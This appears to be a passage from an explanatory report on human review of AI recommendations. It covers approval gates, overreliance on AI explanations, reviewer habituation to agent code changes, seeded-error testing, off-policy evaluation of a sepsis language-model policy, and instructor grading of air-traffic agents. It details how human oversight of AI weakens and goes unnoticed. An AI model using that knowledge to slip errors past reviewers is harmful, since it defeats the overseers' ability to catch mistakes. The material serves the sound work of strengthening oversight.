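The average with AI is 0.05 higher than either average alone, but neither manager made a better decision than the best one already available. The company could get the same result without collaboration by replacing the weaker manager with the AI.

Something like this may explain much of the gain in the classroom. The average individual gain across the three products was only about 0.02, compared with a population gain of 0.05. The individual gain was statistically significant for only one product:

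| Product | Average individual gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 |
| Blazer | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 |
| Trousers | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 |

The LLM did well on the blazer without help. Of the participants who saw only the rule's recommendation for that product, 70% scored no higher than the LLM.

### Estimating how many people benefit

An average gain near zero could mean that nobody benefits, or that some people gain while others lose. Nobody managed the same product both with and without the LLM, so the team couldn't calculate any one person's gain, but it could calculate a minimum for the share of people who benefit.

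The method compares two distributions. F_a(t) is the share of people whose benchmark, the better of their own score and the AI's, is at or below some score t. F_b(t) is the share whose score with the AI is at or below t. Then:

share who benefit ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t) over all t

Suppose that 70% of people have a benchmark of 0.50 or less, but only 30% score 0.50 or less with the AI, so the other 70% score above 0.50 with it. At least 40% of people must be in both groups of 70%, because 70 + 70 − 100 = 40. These people all score above their benchmark with the AI, so at least 40% benefit. The true share may be higher, since someone who goes from 0.52 to 0.60 also benefits but isn't in both groups.

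| Product | Minimum share who benefit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% |

Baek and colleagues therefore estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people benefit, and call these figures conservative. The formula is conservative, but estimates from small groups can be too high, and each combination of product and mode had only about 21 people. Two random groups of 21 from the same population would show a largest gap of up to about 17 percentage points on average by chance. The gap also can't be negative, so a 95% range that excludes zero is weak evidence here. The swimwear result is probably too large to be chance, but the other two are much less certain.

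### How far the classroom result applies

The game had an ordering rule, an LLM and a person, but no learned policy. A neural network's mistakes may be harder to recognise than the rule's, which are simple enough for a student to spot. The participants working "without AI" still had the rule's recommendation, so the experiment measured what the LLM adds to a person who already has an optimiser.

The study used small, fast language models. A stronger model might detect lost orders more reliably and leave people less to correct, or give them better reasons for its recommendations. The participants were students managing three products in a game. A purchasing manager has more experience and can phone the supplier, but also has other work to do.

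The biggest difference from many approval gates is that participants entered their own quantity, so someone who suspected that trousers were going missing could raise the order. With only "approve" and "reject" buttons, that person would have had to accept an order that was too small or block it and end up with even less stock. The result supports gates that let the manager edit the order, but may not apply to gates that only offer approval or rejection.

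### Most combinations do worse than the better partner

The classroom gain is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Their 2024 meta-analysis had covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Both used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores:

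| Meta-analysis | Person with AI compared with person alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| October 2026 | +0.53 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of −0.35 puts the average combined result at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results.

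Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. People working with AI did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

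The new estimate of −0.35 is less reliable than the number of papers suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the loss appeared again in an almost entirely new set of studies, so it is hard to dismiss as a feature of older AI.

### What explanations do to reliance

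Explanations are the usual remedy for poor review. An explanation can be faithful or plausible, as described above. It can also have *utility*, which is Sun's (2026) term in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* for helping people achieve their goal. A reviewer's goal is to accept good proposals and stop bad ones.

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the AI when a person should make it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling of trust. To measure it, researchers need to count how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. An explanation that raises both rates equally makes the AI more convincing but doesn't help reviewers tell right outputs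 from wrong ones.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found signs of this problem. They gave 320 people a short list of facts and asked them to predict whether a student would pass a course or a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

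Explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, and mildly persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance fell back somewhat when the explanations were extremely persuasive in tone, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. An unplanned analysis showed that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. Even a neutral explanation can therefore cause overreliance.

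Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had a much better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. They gave ten questions to 80 students in four groups. ChatGPT-5's answers were right for six questions and wrong for four. *Recovery* is the share of wrong AI answers that a student replaced with the right one:

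| What students saw | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the LLM's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's 60%, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

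The study had only 20 students in each group and no group that answered without AI, so it can't establish complementarity. The gain in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously. The gain in recovery is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error.

### When review makes an accurate AI worse

Agreement and recovery help explain why combinations tend to lose when the AI is strong. If the AI is right with probability q, the reviewer agrees with right answers at rate a, and recovers from wrong ones at rate r, then:

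accuracy after review = a·q + r·(1 − q)

This is higher than q only if q is below r / (r + 1 − a). For the students with LLM explanations, the limit is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.108) ≈ 81%. If the same students reviewed an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 87%:

0.892 × 0.95 + 0.475 × 0.05 ≈ 0.87

They would fix about half of a small number of mistakes and spoil about a tenth of a large number of right answers. (This assumes that they would behave the same way with a better AI, although they might learn to trust it more.)

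Lower accuracy doesn't make the review pointless, because mistakes differ in cost. In the earlier warehouse example, a wrong order costs $6,000, a mistaken rejection $500 and a review $25. With a detection rate of 47.5% and a false rejection rate of 10.8%, the break-even probability is:

(25 + 0.108 × 500) / (0.475 × 6,000 + 0.108 × 500) ≈ 2.7%

If 5% of orders were wrong, review would save money even though it increased the number of wrong decisions. The meta-analyses don't weight mistakes by their cost to a particular business, so their negative average isn't enough to decide whether a company should keep its approval gate. It is still a strong reason not to send every order through the gate.

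### Why reviewers do better on some tasks

Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Students who saw its answer with an LLM's explanation followed 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes. They were not significantly more accurate than students who saw the AI's answer alone.

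Without AI, these students solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so even those who suspected a mistake would often have failed to find the right answer. In the inventory game, by contrast, people with only the rule's advice scored nearly as well as the LLM (0.466 versus 0.482). A reviewer who is roughly as good as the AI can correct it more often, particularly if the two make different mistakes.

It probably also matters whether the reviewer can check the explanation. A law student can compare each step of a written argument with the logic question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation of a visual pattern is harder to use because the reader has to translate it back into shapes. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, the facts didn't determine the answer. A student with good study habits may still fail, so an explanation could sound sensible and follow from the facts even when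 the prediction was wrong. The lost shipment is more like the logic questions, because the manager can look up the tracking record.

Feedback is another candidate. The inventory players saw demand, deliveries and profit in every period, so they could learn when the recommendations were going wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. They then compared the results, again using Hedges' g against the better partner alone:

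| | Average g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People who get feedback may learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the difference could come from something else about the tasks. The positive figure also comes from only 24 results, and its range includes zero.

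Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy, so feedback is not enough by itself. It may help only when people can connect a mistake with something they could have noticed, as they can when a delivery never arrives.

These studies differ in too many ways for us to separate the causes. Reviewers' ability to check the AI's claims seems to matter most for an approval system, and it is also what a designer can most easily change.

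### Whether reviewers become less careful

All of these experiments were short. A manager who has approved 200 good orders may look less closely at the next one, a change called *habituation*. The simulated reviewer described earlier tired according to an assumed formula, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation in real reviews.

They studied proposed code changes that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to public software projects. Their data covered seven months and 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes. Comparing the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, they found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Dividing each person's reviews into tenths shows a larger change:

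| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue. The increase probably reflects a growing backlog more than slower reading.

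Approval rates may instead have risen because the code improved, since all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, but think habituation fits the data better, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This argument is weak because reviewers comment mainly when they find problems, so better code would produce the same pattern.

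Their other checks rule out some explanations. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain the rise. The rise was also more closely related to how many changes a person had reviewed than to the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement from software updates.

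But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would lead to better code. The study shows that approvals rise and comments fall, but not whether more bad code gets through. A company could test this with *seeded errors*, which are known bad proposals that it puts in the queue and blocks from execution.

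### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

One common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice, so that they form an opinion of their own. Cohen and colleagues used this order in a study of 27 students with the visual puzzles. Each student chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, with a chance to change their choice each time:

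| | Before AI | After AI's answer | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, while the explanation raised only confidence. When the AI disagreed with them, the students who were initially least confident adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Deciding first apparently leads people to defend their own answer, which helps if they are right and hurts if they are wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first improved decisions.

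In the warehouse, the manager would need to see the right evidence before choosing a quantity. A careful manager who saw only the old stock record would also choose 400 units, and that agreement would seem to confirm the policy's proposal. The request could instead show the supplier's email and the tracking data first, ask for a quantity, and only then reveal the proposals for 400 and 1,200 units. This would take longer, so it suits a few large orders better than hundreds of small ones.

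Another remedy is to ask people only about the cases in which the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues tried this on puzzle answers they had already collected. They accepted the AI's answer when its top option was far more probable than the next, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the rule still needs a test with new participants. It also can't catch confident mistakes, and in the LSAT study the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

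Dividing the work may help too. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they were comparing separate studies, not running a controlled test. For the lost shipment, the policy could calculate the order while the manager judges only whether the 800 units will arrive, because a phone call gives the manager an advantage there.

To counter habituation, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. They tested none of these measures. The last would also provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, but it works best for approved orders, because the company may never learn whether a rejected order would have been a good one.

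## Testing the whole pipeline

Suppose a company has tested each part of its ordering system separately. The policy gets 5% of orders wrong, the LLM agent misses 20% of wrong orders, and the reviewer misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the share of orders that are wrong and still go out is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

But the reviewer may relax when the agent reports no problem. If the reviewer misses 90% of the errors that the agent missed, the share is three times as high:

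0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.009, or 0.9%

That is nine bad orders in every 1,000 instead of three, and a separate test of the reviewer might not reveal it. A reviewer who misses 90% of the errors that the agent passed and 15% of those it flagged still misses 30% overall:

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

The company needs to know how often the reviewer misses an error that the agent's report didn't flag, and it can measure this only by testing the agent and the reviewer together. A joint test also counts the mistakes that later stages add, such as when the agent changes a correct order or the reviewer rejects one.

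### When two checks miss the same errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and combining the results of all the systems raised the total to 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems check the same paper.

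An LLM agent might have the same weakness with a request that leaves out the supplier's email, but people may not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. They missed far more than the 30% of errors that the reviewer misses in the example above.

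*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of how people and AI differ, based on their reviews of instruction files for coding agents. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI tool reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught a concern that the tool had missed. The tools commented more on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed missing content. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People can therefore catch much of what an AI misses if they read the material independently instead of relying only on the AI's report.

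The design of the review can also reduce the dependence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in an American food-assistance programme. When people checked only the cases that the AI had flagged, and the AI detected relatively few errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When ordinary reviews also covered unflagged cases, 25 did. With perfect AI detection but no ordinary reviews, only 21 did, because there were some types of error that the AI could not detect. In the warehouse, the manager could similarly check a random sample of the orders that the agent passed without a warning.

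### From old records to live orders

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend testing a complete system in increasingly realistic settings. For the warehouse, there are five steps:

| Test | What the company does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the system on past orders | The results of orders nobody placed, and the reviewer's response |
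| Simulation with faults | Breaks inputs and tools on purpose | Faults that nobody thought to include |
| Running alongside | Gives the system live data but does not send its orders | The effects of its orders |
| Reviewer trial | Has qualified managers answer requests in a realistic queue | The pressure of real consequences |
| Limited use | Lets the system place small, cancellable orders | Rare events and large orders |

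In a replay, the system should receive only the information that was available at the time of the original decision. If the stock database already contains the corrected figure for the lost shipment, the test gives the policy a figure it would not have had that morning. A language model's training data may also include a well-known port strike, so recent records make a fairer test.

The simulation should include failures between the parts of the system. Reid and colleagues suggest unavailable services, delayed responses, corrupted outputs and contradictory results from different tools. For example, the carrier's tracking service might stop responding, or the database might return 8,000 units in transit instead of 800. The test measures whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse. The company can also run the counterfactual tests of explanations described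 earlier in the simulation, because it can change inputs freely there.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar mix of routine tasks, cases outside the system's permitted scope, hostile inputs and late handovers to people. This working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, recommends repeating each test, because an agent that handles a case correctly 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of getting it right five times in a row (0.95⁵). It also sets pass-or-fail conditions that a good average cannot offset, so an agent that pays an unverified bank account would fail even if its other 999 orders were perfect.

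Running the system alongside the existing process shows whether it can handle late data and real emails. If the agent proposes 1,200 units and the current buyer orders 400, the company can later check which was right, but it can't observe how the supplier would have responded to the larger order.

### Comparing four versions of the system

At every step, the company should run the same cases through the optimiser alone, then add the LLM agent, the hard checks and the reviewer one at a time. (In a replay, the reviewer has to be a person answering reconstructed requests, not a guess based on old approvals.) These are invented results for 1,000 orders:

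| Version | Wrong orders executed | Correct orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 50 | 0 |
| With LLM agent | 18 | 0 |
| With LLM agent and hard checks | 14 | 2 |
| With LLM agent, hard checks and reviewer | 8 | 30 |

The agent corrected 40 of the optimiser's 50 wrong orders but made 8 correct ones wrong. The hard checks then blocked 4 wrong orders and 2 correct ones. The reviewer rejected another 6 wrong orders and 28 correct ones.

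The last version has the fewest wrong orders, but it isn't the cheapest. At the earlier costs of $6,000 for a wrong order, $500 for a mistaken rejection and $25 for a review, the reviewer saves $36,000 by preventing six wrong orders but adds about $39,000 in reviews and mistaken rejections. The company would probably do better to send the reviewer only the riskier orders.

The comparison depends partly on which parts the company adds first. If the reviewer would have caught the same four wrong orders as the hard checks, whichever the company adds first will be credited with catching them. Testing the reviewer and optimiser without the LLM agent would help to separate the reviewer's effect from the agent's, and the company needs this test to measure complementarity. Rosenthal's distillation tests, in which an agent often made a good controller worse, show why the comparison must also include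 the optimiser alone.

Detecting the dependence between agent and reviewer from live results alone would be slow. The company would need about 2,600 orders from each of two systems to distinguish a harmful-order rate of 0.3% from one of 0.9% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing with known errors would be much faster, because the miss rates to distinguish are then 30% and 90%.

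### Estimating a policy's value from old records

A replay shows what a new policy would have ordered, but not what would have happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate this from the results of decisions made under another policy. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. For a single decision per record, the *importance-weighted estimator* is:

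estimated value = (1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, and sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the state, action and reward in record i. The old policy μ chose that action with probability μ(aᵢ | sᵢ), and the new policy π would choose it with probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Take two invented records from the same situation. The old policy ordered 400 units half the time and 1,200 units the other half. The new one would order 400 in 20% of cases and 1,200 in 80%:

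| Recorded order | Profit | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 units | $1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $400 |
| 1,200 units | $3,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | $4,800 |

The estimate is ($400 + $4,800) / 2 = $2,600. This matches the direct calculation, 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $3,000.

The method fails if the old policy never ordered 1,200 units. Every record then shows an order of 400 with a weight of 0.2 / 1, so the estimate is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, which in effect counts the larger order as worth $0. Some versions divide by the total weight instead of the number of records, which gives $1,000, the value of always ordering 400. Neither version can estimate the value of ordering 1,200 units, because the records contain no such orders.

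Actions that are merely rare cause a milder form of the problem. If the old policy ordered 1,200 units in 1% of cases, each such record gets a weight of 80, so a few lucky or unlucky weeks can determine the result. The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the effective sample size is 4 / 2.72 ≈ 1.5, so the two records provide about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones.

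The warehouse's policy always gives the same order for the same inputs, so its old records contain no alternative orders for those inputs. A company that plans to use off-policy evaluation can make the current system choose randomly between two acceptable orders and record the probability of each. The company also has to record anything else that influenced the decision. If the old buyer ordered 1,200 units only after a supplier's phone call, and the call isn't in the records, the estimated benefit of the larger order may be due to what the buyer knew.

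When decisions affect each other, the whole sequence needs a single weight, the product of the separate ratios. Ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, and ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. The first sequence therefore counts roughly 59,000 times as much as the second, even though the policies differ only moderately at each step.

### Combining records with predictions

A *doubly robust* estimator uses a model to predict the result of every action, then uses the weighted records to correct its errors. For one decision per record:

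estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

Q̂ is the predicted reward for an action, and V̂ is the average prediction over the actions that the new policy would choose. Suppose the model predicts $1,100 for 400 units and $2,800 for 1,200 units. V̂ is then 0.2 × $1,100 + 0.8 × $2,800 = $2,460. The corrections are 0.4 × −$100 = −$40 and 1.6 × $200 = $320, which average $140. Adding this average to V̂ again gives an estimate of $2,600.

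With enough data, the result is accurate if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. But if an action never appears in the records, nothing can correct the model's prediction for it.

The calculation also requires the new system's probability for each recorded action. A numerical policy can often provide it directly. An LLM agent that writes its recommendation as free text can express the same order in many ways, so it has no obvious single probability for that order. A reviewer's response is even harder to estimate, because old records don't contain the manager's answers to requests that were never sent.

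### How a sepsis system gives its language model exact probabilities

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) solved the probability problem for a language model by giving it a fixed set of actions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat its effects on blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, the system recommends one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions.

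Each recommendation takes four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the patient's measurements as labelled text. The team had trained it to imitate doctors' recorded treatments.
2. A program allows the model to write only a digit from 0 to 4 for each treatment and reads the probability of every digit. If the model gives vasopressor level 1 a probability of 0.3, and fluid level 2 a probability of 0.5 given that choice, the combined action has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
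3. The program draws eight actions from these probabilities. A separate numerical model, which the team calls the critic, ranks them by their estimated effect on survival, and the program picks the best. It gives preference to actions on which the critic's two value estimates roughly agree.
4. Another language model writes the reasons after the choice, so its wording can't influence the treatment.

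Drawing eight candidates and picking one changes the probabilities, but a formula gives the new ones exactly:

P(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

F(a) is the total probability of action a and every action ranked below it, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a. The program picks a when at least one of the eight draws is a and none ranks higher. Suppose the language model gives the best-ranked action a probability of 0.2, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.3. The chance of picking the best is 1⁸ − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. The chance of picking the middle one is 0.8⁸ − 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.17, and the chance of picking the worst is nearly zero.

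Off-policy evaluation needs these probabilities. The same approach could work for the warehouse if the LLM agent had to choose from a fixed list, such as 0, 400, 900 or 1,200 units. The agent would be somewhat less flexible, but the company could evaluate its recommendations on past orders.

### What the sepsis results support

Pei and colleagues trained the system on records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and set aside 500 patients for the final test. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for later outcomes, so a true average must lie between −1 and +1. The table gives the doubly robust estimate and the estimate from the prediction model alone:

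| Policy | Doubly robust | 95% range | Predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −1.498 | −1.996 to 0.838 | 0.395 |
| Language model without training on treatments | 0.181 | −0.281 to 1.013 | 0.308 |
| Language model trained to imitate doctors | −0.108 | −0.367 to 1.411 | 0.583 |
| Model of doctors' usual treatment | 0.667 | 0.644 to 0.691 | 0.567 |
| Full system | 0.881 | 0.762 to 0.968 | 0.685 |

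The full system scored 0.214 higher than the model of doctors' usual treatment, with a 95% range of 0.091 to 0.300. At face value, this is a large improvement.

Other rows give reasons for caution. The estimate for random treatment is below −1, which is impossible for a true average. The language model trained to imitate doctors scored far below the numerical model of the same doctors, although their scores were about equal when based on the predictions alone. Small differences between the two models multiplied over roughly ten decisions per patient.

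For the full system, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients. By the end of the records, one patient had about two thirds of the total weight. The team also limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. Removing this limit barely affected the estimate (0.877 instead of 0.881), which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate still depends on very few patients.

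Pei and colleagues put more trust in the result because both methods favoured the full system, but the methods share a prediction model, and an error in it could affect both. The predictions alone account for 0.118 of the 0.214 advantage. The rest comes from the weighted corrections, which depend mostly on very few patients. The 95% ranges also treat the fitted models as fixed, so they don't include the variation that would come from retraining them.

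At a second hospital, the team kept the same language model but refitted the numerical parts to local patients. The system could choose only the vasopressor level there. Its estimated advantage over usual treatment was 0.058, with a range from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero.

The language model may not have contributed to the gain. When the team replaced it with a small neural network that also imitated doctors, the doubly robust estimate was almost the same (0.880), and the estimate based on predictions alone was slightly higher (0.711). The team acknowledges this and describes the language model's role as structural. The language model read the same measurements as the numerical model and no clinical notes, so it could not find exceptions that were missing from those measurements.

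No doctor reviewed live recommendations either. The paper gives an example of a reviewer lowering a fluid dose, but the evaluated policy did not include that edit. Pei and colleagues say the system needs a prospective evaluation, which follows new patients, before any clinical use. Their method is a useful way to make language-model recommendations testable, but the survival estimates are too fragile to show that patients would benefit.

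### Testing agents against controller training standards

Records and simulators measure results, but a system can get a good result by luck. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) therefore had instructors grade how well AI agents worked. The team included staff from NATS, a British air-traffic-control company that trains its own controllers.

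The test adapts the five-month basic course for new NATS trainees, which follows requirements from the UK regulator. Fifteen workshops with controllers and instructors determined which course objectives an agent should meet. The agents controlled simulated aircraft in fictional airspace. Developers had access to about 30 practice exercises but not to the examination exercises.

Each agent completed three examination runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each run, graded every skill on a four-point scale and wrote down the evidence. A separate certified assessor then read the three reports together and gave a final grade for each skill. The assessor could excuse a small, isolated error but treat a repeated one as a failure of technique. An agent had to be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

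One agent, Hawk, followed rules based on interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, planned routes with an optimisation method. Neither had a language model or an approval gate, so the study tests a way of assessing decisions rather than a complete approval system.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
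| Controlling aircraft | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring areas | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon failed on safety even though no aircraft came too close to another in any of its runs. Controllers must issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late, and Falcon did not always do so. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only near misses. Similarly, a warehouse agent that assumes every shipment will arrive may look safe during a month without losses.

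The written reports also helped the developers, who changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Its planning grade then became satisfactory. The team appears to have used the same three exercises in both rounds, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

To check whether instructors agreed, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64. This is clearly better than chance, but the instructors still differed in some judgments, which makes the separate assessor valuable. They graded agents about as consistently as they graded people.

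The assessment left out communication and human factors, such as how a trainee responds to mistakes. A combined system would need both, because an operator has to understand the agent's proposal and decide whether to accept it. An organisation could extend the test by having the assessor grade the whole exchange between the agent and the operator, including good proposals the operator rejects.

### What to measure in operation

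Once the system is in limited use, the company needs measures that separate good decisions from fast or frequent approvals:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions executed | Harmful actions executed ÷ all actions executed |
| Correct proposals blocked | Correct proposals blocked ÷ all correct proposals |
| Override accuracy | Overrides that improved the action ÷ all overrides |
| Review time | Time from opening a request to answering it |
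| Seeded-error detection | Known errors caught ÷ known errors shown |

The company should calculate override accuracy separately for the agent and the reviewer. In the earlier comparison, the agent changed 48 orders and improved 40 of them, so its override accuracy was 40/48 ≈ 83%. This percentage counts every change equally, so the company should also add up the money gained and lost. A single override that raises an order from 1,200 units to 12,000 can cost more than many good overrides save.

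Review time excludes the wait in the queue, which Reid and colleagues recommend tracking separately, along with the number of approvals per hour. They suggest slowing the agents down, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers when requests exceed what reviewers can handle.

The approval rate is easy to measure but says little on its own. Suppose two managers each review 1,000 proposals, and 50 of those proposals are wrong:

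| | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% |
| Careless manager | 50 of 50 | 900 of 950 | 95% |

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved about 73% of all requests with the conventional prompt and 55% with the consequence statement. This drop was mostly an improvement, because participants approved 37 fewer unsafe requests and only 7 fewer legitimate ones. In another system, the same drop could mean that the agent's proposals had become worse.

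In their draft, Hsu and colleagues would use several signals from the log to judge whether approval is a real check. If reviewers almost never edit or reject a proposal and answer within seconds, they would classify the system as more autonomous than its settings indicate. This is sensible when approval is only a formality, but nearly all of a well-designed system's proposals may deserve approval, and reviewers who know the rule could wait longer before they click. The draft therefore also calls for tests with known errors.

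### Seeding errors safely

Seeded errors, the known bad proposals suggested above as a test for habituation, directly measure how often reviewers catch errors because the company knows the right answer. The company can also use them to test the dependence described at the start of this section by sending some with a warning from the agent and others with a clean report.

If the reviewer catches all 60 seeded errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is still about 5%. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. To lower the limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 out of 300.

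Seeding errors more often produces these numbers sooner. At 20 orders a day, reaching 60 seeded errors takes 150 working days if one request in 50 is seeded, and 30 if one in ten is. But seeding one in ten would raise the share of wrong requests in the earlier comparison from about 1.4% to 11%, and a manager who keeps finding mistakes will probably check more carefully.

An experiment with an AI reviewer supports this concern. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. It checked more figures when it was truthfully told that errors were more common. People may respond differently, but a detection rate measured on a queue full of seeded errors could easily overstate how well reviewers work on ordinary days.

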